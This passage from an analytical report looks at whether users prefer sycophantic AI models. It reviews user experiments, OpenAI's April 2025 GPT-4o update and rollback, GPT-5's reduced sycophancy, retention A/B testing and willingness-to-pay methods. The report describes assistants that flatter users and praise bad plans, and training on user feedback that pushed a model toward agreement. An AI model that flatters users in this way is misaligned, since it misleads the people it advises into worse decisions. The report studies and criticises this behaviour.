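The more sycophantic chatbot may have scored slightly lower on usefulness because its advice was worse. It stated fewer objective facts and, in tasks with a right answer, gave it less often. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors in those tasks, despite its bias towards the participant's leaning. Participants did not know which version they had, but they could notice when a chat gave them little useful information.

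The question about reusing the chatbot was also a rough measure of preference. Someone who asked for a different one would get both a different model and different instructions, and couldn't ask for the same model with less flattery. Participants didn't compare the two versions side by side either. Most people stayed with the one they had just used, and some may have done so out of habit, which would make any preference harder to detect.

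### A preferred level of agreement

The two results can both be true if users like some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users may have a "bliss point", the economists' term for the amount of something a person likes best. A user may therefore find a balanced assistant cold and a gushing one tiresome.

A simple formula shows how one person could produce both results. Let *s* be the percentage of an assistant's arguments that support the user's leaning, and let *m* be the percentage this user likes best. Suppose that the user's liking for the assistant falls with the square of the distance between the two:

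*U*(*s*) = *A* − *k* · (*s* − *m*)²

Here *A* is how much the user would like an assistant at exactly the preferred level, and *k* is how much deviations from that level matter. A user offered two assistants picks the one whose *s* is closer to *m*. A perfectly balanced assistant has *s* = 50. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot has *s* = 62, and their more sycophantic one has *s* = 77.

A user whose preferred level is *m* = 66 is 16 points from the balanced assistant, 4 from the ordinary one and 11 from the more sycophantic one. This user would choose the more sycophantic assistant over the balanced one, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did, but would choose the ordinary assistant over both. The same is true of anyone whose preferred level is between 63.5, halfway between the balanced and more sycophantic assistants, and 69.5, halfway between the ordinary and more sycophantic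 ones. The two findings can therefore both be true without anyone changing their mind. However, the preferred levels are invented, and nobody has placed Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants on this scale. Real users may also mind too little support more than too much, or the reverse.

The second experiment did not test whether users want a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. It compared the ordinary chatbot, at *s* = 62, with one at *s* = 77, and by the formula every user with a preferred level below 69.5 would favour the ordinary one. This includes a person at 66, who wants slightly more support than the ordinary chatbot gives, and a person at 50, who wants an even balance and would switch to a less sycophantic product if one were offered. Conlon and Schwardmann say their result does not mean people dislike sycophancy as such, only that people do not want more than the ordinary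 chatbot already provides. To measure demand for less sycophancy, they would have needed a third chatbot that was less sycophantic than the ordinary one, and ideally one that judged each leaning on its merits.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so a company that removed much of the flattery from its assistant would go beyond what their experiment tested. The experiment on personal advice tested assistants that gave no support or actively objected, and most people chose the sycophantic one instead. Neither study tested an assistant somewhat less agreeable than today's, which a cautious company would probably try first.

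A small average effect can also hide large differences among users. Under the formula, moving from the ordinary to the more sycophantic chatbot costs a user

*U*(62) − *U*(77) = 30 · *k* · (69.5 − *m*)

A user at *m* = 55 loses 435*k* and a user at *m* = 83 gains 405*k*. Their average loss is only 15*k*, which would look like indifference even though both care a great deal. The near-zero effects in the table could therefore mean that users hardly care either way, or that groups with opposite tastes cancel out. The choice among three assistants suggests that tastes vary at least somewhat, because 45.4% of participants did not choose the assistant that the majority picked.

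### Personal and practical questions

The preferred level may also depend on the question. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may mainly want to be understood, while someone working out a tax bill wants the right figure. If so, the same user would have a high *m* in the first conversation and a lower one in the second, and the two experiments' results would differ because one was about private life and the other was about money.

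Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's other results fit this explanation. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather use a chat on this task or save it for a later one. They were more eager to consult the AI on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less eager on moral ones. They also found the chats more useful and more enjoyable on the tasks where they had wanted them. On such tasks, people seem to enjoy a chatbot partly because it helps, so it becomes less appealing when flattery replaces information. The baker's question about whether subscriptions will cover the cost of deliveries is a task like this, although the baker's hopes also make it personal.

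Neither study can show how much of the difference comes from the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the preference for the sycophantic assistant held across topics, but all their topics were personal. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral choices, but these were standardised exercises about small sums and hypothetical policies, and participants had no history with anyone involved. An experiment could separate the effect of the subject from that of the assistants only by offering the same assistants for both kinds of question.

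### When agreement becomes too obvious

An older experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), tested an assistant built to agree with whatever users said. It gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants wrote down a first answer, consulted an assistant and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used the version built to agree. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

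Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. This goes against the idea that people always prefer agreement. But an assistant that repeats the user's own guess about Napoleon is obviously useless, so people had little reason to keep using it.

To find out whether people distrusted the sycophantic version because it had misled them or because it agreed with them, Carro also told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic version throughout without being told the correct answers, 15 described its answers as unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. One of the few people who praised it said "it was nice to make me believe in my answer". On a standard questionnaire about general trust in language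 models, however, the sycophantic version caused a significant fall only among people who had learned the correct answers.

Carro acknowledges that the assistant's agreement in the experiment was highly exaggerated, so it is unclear whether the tone or the substance put people off. Carro also excluded 70 participants (41%), some of them because the sycophantic version had gone back to giving accurate answers, which left out the milder and more realistic form of sycophancy. Many participants noticed that something was odd, and 38% of the sycophantic group said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as going back to standard ChatGPT. In terms of the formula, Carro tested an assistant close to *s* = 100 on questions where most people want the truth.

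How users respond to agreement can also depend on the assistant's tone. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving vehicles with a chatbot, separately varying whether it complimented them and whether it adjusted its opinion to match theirs. Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it also complimented users.

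People may therefore judge total ingratiation, reading either agreement or praise as sincere but distrusting the two together. This would favor an assistant that is warm in tone but independent in its views, because it could say kind things with less risk of seeming insincere than a sycophantic assistant. However, trusting an assistant is not the same as choosing it, and people are less sensitive about their opinions on self-driving cars than about a quarrel at home.

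### Disagreement that looks like bias

A candid assistant also has to persuade users that its objections are fair. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this on political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their views on a divisive issue, such as gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no special instructions, one told to validate their beliefs, or one told to challenge them.

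People preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the disagreeing one, and chose it more often when they could. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. Both chatbots took a side, so participants probably judged bias relative to their own views and didn't notice it in the chatbot that agreed with them.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes how the third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated one-sided facts from mere validation or disagreement. People's enjoyment came from the validation, so a company might be able to drop the slanted facts and keep much of the appeal. But it would still have to deal with seeming biased whenever the facts went against the customer.

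Whether people see a disagreeing assistant as objective seems to depend on the setting. They called it biased when the subject was politics, but in the personal conflicts studied by Cheng and colleagues, they rated the sycophantic and the disapproving assistant as equally objective. Stanford University suggests that the flattery escaped notice partly because the models seldom wrote that a user was "right" and tended to express support in neutral, academic-sounding language. Among Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, those who chose the challenging assistant gave its objectivity as a reason. They had already decided that they liked it, so they may be unusual in taking an objection as a sign of fairness. Advertising an assistant as objective would appeal to them, but customers who see every objection as bias wouldn't believe the claim.

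### Who picks the challenging assistant

Between a fifth and a quarter of participants wanted to continue with the challenging assistant, and very little is known about them beyond the reason they gave. The topic of conversation did not clearly predict which assistant people chose, so there is no clear evidence that people with career questions preferred the challenging assistant or that people with relationship problems preferred a sympathetic one.

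In the three-week study, the sycophantic assistant made people more inclined to take problems to it. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that this or the assistant's other effects depended on how strong someone's social network was, how agreeable they were or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. This is indirect evidence that sycophantic assistants don't appeal only to lonely or unusually trusting people, and that a company could not find buyers for a challenging one simply by looking for customers with the opposite traits.

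Experience with AI may also affect which assistant people choose. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after talking to the ordinary chatbot than less frequent users did. They may have learned to discount its support for their views and focus on the information it gave. People who do this can still learn a lot from a sycophantic assistant, which might make them less willing to switch to a candid one. Or they might be tired of doing the discounting themselves and want to switch. The result concerns how people use advice, so it doesn't show which assistant they would choose.

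It is also unclear whether the people who chose the challenging assistant are a distinct kind of person. Each participant chose only once, after nine turns of conversation about a single problem. Someone who picked the challenging assistant for a decision about a job might pick the sycophantic one after a bereavement. Ibrahim and colleagues would have needed to bring the same people back with different problems to see whether their choices changed.

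## What companies' A/B tests show about retention

Companies that run AI assistants see the same people return over months with different problems, and they can use A/B tests to compare how long people keep using different versions. They seldom publish the results. Nearly everything the public knows about flattery and retention comes from OpenAI's own statements and from its employees who spoke to reporters.

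### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested small training changes separately, combined the promising ones, and trained the model on several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct and whether users liked them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

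A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an objection to the baker's plan scores 0.3 points higher than an approval on the main signal, but 0.5 points lower in the thumbs data. If the thumbs data count half as much as the main signal, they give the approval only a 0.25-point advantage, so the objection still scores higher overall. If they count 70% as much, that advantage grows to 0.35 points, the approval scores higher overall, and training starts to push the model towards approving.

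Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model with fixed sets of questions, safety checks and hands-on trials by experienced staff. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Results from the fixed tests were generally good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who tried the model thought it felt slightly off. The users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it based on their response.

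OpenAI did not say whether these users came back more often. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that they did. Engineers A/B tested a handful of the many candidate versions they had made. The standout was a version employees came to call HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

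| | OpenAI's published account | Employees' accounts to the New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| **Result of the A/B test** | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were likelier to come back daily |
| **Doubts before release** | Some testers found it slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy |
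| **Cause** | Several changes combined, probably including the thumbs data | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked |

The accounts differ most on whether staff recognised the problem in time. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a warning about sycophancy specifically but gave more weight to the usage figures.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. On Tuesday afternoon its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would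 hopefully get it later that day, as Fortune reported.

The quick reversal is weak evidence about whether flattery drives customers away. HH was available for less than a week, so few monthly subscribers would have reached a renewal date. Its replacement, which employees called GG, was also sycophantic, so users who disliked flattery got less of it but still didn't get a candid assistant. GG was one of the updates that Altman had publicly called too "sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

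### What the higher return rate means

The employees' report is the most direct public evidence that a more sycophantic assistant can bring people back more often. It seems to conflict with the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which extra sycophancy did not make people more eager to use the same chatbot again. But neither OpenAI nor the employees have disclosed how large the increase was, how long the test ran or how many people took part. For a company with 500 million weekly users, a "small number" could be several hundred thousand people.

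The test compared versions of GPT-4o that differed in more than how readily they agreed with users. The team that objected to HH thought it did too much to keep conversations going, as well as too much to validate users. Ending every answer with an inviting question could bring people back even if the model agreed with them no more than before, and so could better memory. OpenAI also picked the best performer from a handful of candidates. This tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because the top version has usually benefited from chance, though the exaggeration would be small with very large groups of users.

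Other employees described a similar pattern over a longer period to the Wall Street Journal (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, a comparison that ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. One person who worked on the model said daily use then rose by "a 'wow' bump", well beyond statistical significance.

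Early versions trained this way were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, although they did far better than expected in public votes on Chatbot Arena. The test results make it less likely that people came back because the model had become more capable. They may have come back for clearer writing or a friendlier manner, which those tests would not measure. The usage figures came from internal dashboards, and the article does not describe them as a comparison between randomly assigned groups, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

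### How test users could like a version that others hated

An A/B test can favour a version that millions of people detest, because it measures averages. Complaints come from whoever feels strongly enough to make them. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If 1% of them found the new version unbearable, that would be five million people, more than enough to fill social media with examples. Suppose, using invented rates, that their chance of returning the next day fell from 40% to 20%, while everyone else's rose from 40% to 40.5%. The average would still rise by about 0.3 points.

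Some users may also have changed their minds as they received more praise. A Fortune (2025) reporter who had asked ChatGPT for feedback on outlines said it felt good at first to be told of "great instincts", but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

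A longer test could have distinguished between the two explanations, but OpenAI withdrew HH too soon. The higher return rate should have lasted if a small minority hated HH and most people mildly liked it, but shrunk and perhaps reversed if people were tiring of the praise. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is some evidence against the second explanation, since the sycophantic assistant kept its advantage across 12 conversations. But the researchers chose the topics, and nobody has compared how strongly that assistant and HH flattered users.

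Publicity probably also mattered. Someone in an A/B test sees only the praise for their own idea and usually has no reason to think the assistant has changed. After the release, people could see screenshots of the assistant giving the same praise to deliberately terrible ideas. The baker who was pleased by the praise for the subscription plan might feel differently after learning that the assistant had also praised the soggy cereal cafe.

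Complaints and return visits also measure different things. A person can mock ChatGPT in public and open it again the next morning to finish a report. Retention shows that the product was still their best or most habitual option, but they may have disliked its manner throughout.

### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, on prompts designed to draw out sycophantic replies, the rate of such replies fell from 14.5% for the latest GPT-4o to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, but said that GPT-5 also brought "other measurable gains", so users continued to have high-quality conversations. It gave no satisfaction figures, so readers cannot tell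 whether those gains fully made up for any loss.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the model, reports that in early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI had therefore randomly given some customers a much less sycophantic model. Its A/B tests normally cover usage patterns, so it probably also knows whether those customers came back as often, but the system card's discussion of sycophancy does not include that result.

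Two months after the launch, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message. In it, Turley warned of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

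OpenAI made its assistant less validating, and within two months it was worried about usage. The memo shows that a senior manager saw a connection between the new model and weak engagement, but it is poor evidence that disagreement was the reason, because so much else had changed.

GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sent each query to one of them. With web search on, its answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. It also used fewer emojis and was less effusive. Many users complained that it was cold or that they had lost a companion, and these complaints concern tone more than substance.

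When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it made the model the only option in ChatGPT without notice and the router failed immediately, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, so the company soon gave paying users access to older models again. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should give people several months to move between models. Someone who had built a working routine around GPT-4o had reason to be angry even if GPT-5 flattered them just as much.

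Google also released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5 came out, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes another change to ChatGPT, an October 3 update to the default model to respond better to people in distress. A comparison of usage before and after August therefore mixes the effect of less flattery with the effects of a new product, a failed launch and a stronger rival.

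The 5% goal was not a retention target either. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week and half of them use it on a given day. A 5% increase in those 400 million daily users would be 20 million people. OpenAI could add them by attracting 40 million new weekly users who behave like the existing ones, which would require no change in how existing customers feel about the assistant. It could also keep the same weekly users and raise the share who open ChatGPT on a given day from 50% to 52.5%.

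ChatGPT still reached a record 910 million weekly users, according to Palazzolo and Drew's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, although OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025. Any loss from reduced sycophancy evidently didn't stop growth, but it may have slowed it. In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o popular. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable.

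### Disclosures in 2026

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* relayed that the rate at which subscribers were leaving remained a challenge. Cancellations are better evidence of what users will pay for than daily visits are, but the cause of these is unclear. Anthropic was gaining ground in coding and business sales at the time, and nobody has published cancellation rates for users who got more or less flattery.

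Such figures may come out through the courts. In June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight states filed separate lawsuits in October, arguing that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it focuses on product safety and has built industry-leading protections for younger users.

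A private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement and keep users talking. Even if a court upheld this claim, its finding would concern the company's design choices. Showing whether agreeing with users kept them coming back would still require results from users randomly assigned to different versions.

### A test that would answer the question

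A useful test would compare two versions of the same model with the same knowledge, memory, speed and features. One would lean towards the user's view as much as an ordinary assistant does, and the other would judge each plan on its merits. Both would have to be equally warm. With enough users, the company could add a colder variant of each version to measure the effects of tone and substance separately.

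The company would have to assign the versions at random. ChatGPT already lets people choose a "candid" personality, but comparing those who choose it with those who don't would mostly show how the two groups differ. People who choose it may be heavier users, or more likely to use ChatGPT for work, and might stay longer whichever personality they used.

The trial should last at least six months, and preferably a year. By then the baker would have delivered the bread and seen the accounts, and monthly subscribers would have had several chances to cancel. The company should report the results month by month, since flattery could raise retention at first but lower it later. It should also report how the effect varied among users, because a small average gain could hide a group that left in disgust.

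Counting only visits could make the less helpful assistant look better. If the candid assistant settles the baker's question in one conversation, while the sycophantic one leads to six cheerful conversations about packaging, the sycophantic one will get more visits. Heavy use is also an unreliable sign of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Struggling people may use it more, but a company that counted only visits would still rate them as the users it served best.

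The trial therefore also needs to record cancellations and the results of the advice. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a piece of code runs. For other tasks, the company could ask users a few months later what they decided and whether they regret it. It would have to include people who had stopped using the assistant, and probably pay them to answer, because those who stay are more likely to have had good experiences. The candid version might reduce visits without increasing cancellations, which would hurt a service that depends on advertising much more than one that depends on subscriptions.

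### How many users the test needs

Suppose that 60% of users are still active after six months with the ordinary version, and that the company wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. If it had 100 million subscribers paying $20 a month, half a point would be 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month, so even a difference this small would be worth knowing about. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

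*n* ≈ 16 · *p* · (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the retention rate and *d* is the difference to detect. The 16 reflects two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's *power*), and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. Here *p* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.005, so

*n* ≈ 16 · 0.6 · 0.4 / 0.005² = 153,600

or about 154,000 users per group. The rule rounds up slightly, and a fuller calculation gives about 151,000. Two groups of this size would have made up about one in 2,600 of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI could run such a test easily.

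University researchers could not reliably detect small changes in retention, because detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. If Ibrahim and colleagues divided their 1,364 participants equally among the three assistants, each group had about 341. With 84% of people completing the study, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. The study found no significant difference in dropout among the assistants, but it could have missed one large enough to worry a subscription business.

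The overall effect may well be as small as half a percentage point, because the two versions will often give the same answer. Requests for recipes or translations, for example, give the assistant little to disagree with. Retention across all users would fall by half a point if, over six months, only 10% of them asked something on which the versions differ materially and candour lowered retention in that group by five points.

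The company could detect the drop with a much smaller trial by comparing only the users whose answers would differ materially between the two versions. It would generate both answers to every question but show only the one from the user's assigned version. In both groups, it would start tracking a user the first time the two answers differed materially. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,540 of these users per group. If one in ten users is affected, each group needs roughly 15,400 users in all. That is a tenth as many people as the trial would otherwise need, though generating two answers to every question would raise the computing cost per user.

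## How much people would pay for disagreement

To measure how much extra people would pay for candour, researchers need to know the most each person would pay for a more candid assistant and for a less candid one. Subscriptions don't show this, since someone who stays for a year at $20 a month might have been willing to pay $21 or $80. Asking people directly doesn't work well either, because buyers who hope for a low price have a reason to understate the figure, and survey respondents who will never have to pay can name any figure.

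### Getting people to name an honest price

The simplest method is a price list. The baker sees a column of prices, say from $0 to $40 in steps of $2, and decides whether to take a month of the assistant at each price. If the baker says yes up to $20 and no from $22, a month is worth between $20 and $22 to the baker. The researcher then picks one row at random and carries out the baker's decision at that price, so the baker has a reason to answer every row truthfully.

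The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism replaces the list with a single bid. As *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines it, each person submits a bid, a computer draws a random price, and the person gets the product if the bid is at least as high as the price. The buyer pays the drawn price, which may be well below the bid.

An honest bid is best because the bid decides only whether the baker buys, never how much the baker pays. Suppose the assistant is worth $20 to the baker. Bidding $26 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $20 and $26, and then the baker overpays. Bidding $14 changes it only if the price falls between $14 and $20, and then the baker misses a bargain. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and *M*, the average gain from bidding *b* for something worth *v* is

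*G*(*b*) = (*v* · *b* − *b*²/2) / *M*

which is highest when *b* equals *v*. The formula also shows a weakness. With *M* at $40, the honest bid gains $5.00 on average and the $26 bid gains $4.55. A bid that is 30% too high therefore costs the baker only 45 cents, which is not much of a reason to think hard about the figure.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used this mechanism with real money. Participants bid part of a fixed endowment for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. Someone who cares only about the money and bids $0.25 must think the chance of success is about 50%. Researchers could measure what people would pay for candour in a similar way, by taking bids on a candid assistant and an ordinary one before tasks with a right answer, though the result might not carry over to advice about quarrels or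 careers.

In a choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical plans that differ in price and several features, and the researcher works out what each feature is worth from their choices instead of asking them to name a price. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, had 1,999 American users each make six choices between two plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Removing sponsored content raised the chance that someone chose a plan by 6.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by slightly more than one point. Zou therefore values the removal of sponsored content at $6.46 a month, the price cut that would have had the same effect.

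All of these methods work best when people already know what the product is worth to them. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* shows mathematically that the random-price mechanism can produce poor estimates when people don't know the product's value to them and finding out takes effort. The baker has probably never counted how many past plans were wrong, or how many of the errors an assistant could have caught. The baker's bid would therefore be more informative after several months of using the assistant than after only reading a description of it.

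### A premium from two bids

Suppose five people have used an ordinary and a candid version of the same assistant, each version for a month. They then bid for another month of each. A computer picks one of the two versions before it draws a price, so nobody buys both or bids less for one because they already have the other.

| | Bid for the ordinary version | Bid for the candid version | Premium for candour |
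|---|---|---|---|
| **Baker** | $20 | $26 | +$6 |
| **Student** | $12 | $5 | −$7 |
| **Landlord** | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| **Lawyer** | $30 | $50 | +$20 |
| **Teacher** | $18 | $14 | −$4 |
| **Average** | $19 | $22 | +$3 |

*Invented figures.*

The average premium is $3, but without the lawyer it would be −$1.25. The landlord, whose premium is the median, would pay nothing extra. If the company sold the ordinary version for $15 and the candid one for $20, the baker and the lawyer would buy the candid version, the teacher would buy the ordinary one, the landlord would be just willing to buy the ordinary one, and the student would buy neither. A study that reports only an average premium leaves out most of what a company would need to set its prices.

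The baker's $6 is also small compared with what good advice can save. In the invented example from the start of the report, a candid assistant's advice was worth $205 per plan. At that rate, a $6 monthly premium would pay for itself if the baker made one such plan every 34 months. Someone who refuses to pay it may make very few risky plans, doubt that the assistant would catch their mistakes, or dislike being corrected enough to give up the savings. A researcher couldn't tell these reasons apart from the bid alone, and would also have to ask people how often they expect to be wrong and how often they expect the assistant to notice.

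### Bids that cost nothing

Most studies of AI assistants ask for hypothetical bids, which tend to be high because people spending imaginary money don't have to consider what else it could buy. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) similarly says that surveys predict behaviour poorly because respondents give up nothing by answering. Participants in its experiment received a $15 bonus allocation and could bid for premium access to the model whose writing they preferred, but the paper still describes the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

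*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) relies on hypothetical bids, which participants don't have to pay. It cites a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that these are not very different from real bids. In that review, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, though a few studies found far higher ratios.

If everyone exaggerated by 35%, the baker's bids of $20 and $26 would become $27 and $35.10, and the premium would grow from $6 to $8.10. That would be tolerable, because anyone who would really pay less for candour would still bid less for it. The more serious risk is that people exaggerate only their bid for the candid version, since it sounds good to say that one would pay for honesty. The teacher's real bid of $14 for that version would then become $18.90, slightly more than the $18 bid for the ordinary one, and someone who dislikes candour would appear willing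 to pay extra for it.

Privacy is a useful comparison because people also say they value it. The choices in Zou's experiment imply that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Part of the gap may come from ignorance, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote. Zou treats the dollar figures as relative values that can rank features but not predict what people would pay.

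### Prices for neighbouring features

No published study appears to have asked people to bid on a candid and an ordinary version of the same assistant. The largest relevant choice experiment does not vary the assistants' candour. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan to have about 5,000 Americans each make ten choices among assistants that differ in provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee. They mainly want to learn how people would respond to a public-sector assistant.

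Zou's respondents would pay $6.46 for unsponsored answers, which is at least a price for removing a bias. But hardly anyone enjoys answers that favour an advertiser, whereas many users like sycophantic answers because they favour the user's own view. The value of unsponsored answers also stayed flat as tasks became more sensitive, while the value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 to $15.24. If people wanted unslanted advice most when a subject mattered to them personally, one would expect the value of unsponsored answers to rise too.

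*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to putting a price on sycophancy, although it set out to study personalisation. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four unlabelled models at once, on topics that included their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. One was a standard Llama model. The researchers trained two others on the earlier ratings, one on everybody's and one with an added adjustment for the individual. The fourth received a written description of the user. After each round, participants bid up to $10, hypothetically, for a weekly subscription to each model, under the random-price rules.

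| | Bid compared with the standard model, per week | Rating compared with the standard model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on ratings, adjusted to the individual** | +$0.43 | +5.8 |
| **Trained on everybody's ratings** | +$0.33 | +4.3 |
| **Given a description of the user** | −$0.22 | −3.6 |

*Results from Kirk and colleagues.*

The two models trained on ratings also scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, as judged by another AI model. So people offered more money for the more sycophantic models, but these models also wrote longer and more specific answers and acted more like a friend. Kirk and colleagues compared the traits statistically, holding length constant, and found that one extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, and one extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher.

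These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the sycophancy was worth. A half-point difference in sycophancy corresponds to about 1.1 rating points. The two trained models scored 6.9 points above the average of the other two, so sycophancy accounts for about 16% of their lead. Bids for them were also $0.49 a week higher, and 16% of that is 8 cents a week, or about 35 cents a month. The estimate assumes that bids rise in proportion to ratings and that sycophancy caused the higher ratings, though users may instead have steered the models they liked into friendlier conversations. It also covers only a small difference in sycophancy. Still, it suggests that a company could reduce sycophancy a little without cutting its price much, and that more specific answers could easily make up the loss.

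### A price for an assistant that fits the user's ratings

The registered trial by Caprini and colleagues varies whether an AI is right and whether it agrees with the participant. As a secondary outcome, each participant states what they would pay for access to an AI that best fits the ratings they gave. For this outcome, the researchers plan to pool the people who learned the correct answers before rating with those who learned them afterwards. They expect to be able to detect effects of roughly 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations for each set of questions.

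This bid measures how much a participant would pay for an AI that suits their taste, whether they prefer agreement or correction. Suppose one participant gives five stars to answers that agree with them, another gives five stars to answers that correct their mistakes, and each would pay $5 for an AI fitted to their ratings. The first would be paying for sycophancy and the second for candour, but the average bid would be $5, the same as if every participant wanted sycophancy.

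Caprini and colleagues could learn more by comparing the bids of people who gave higher ratings for agreement with the bids of people who gave higher ratings for correction. If the second group bid more, a service that adapts to its users would earn more from those who want candour. But this wouldn't show how much more a person would pay for candour, because that requires two bids from the same person.

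### GPT-4o behind a subscription

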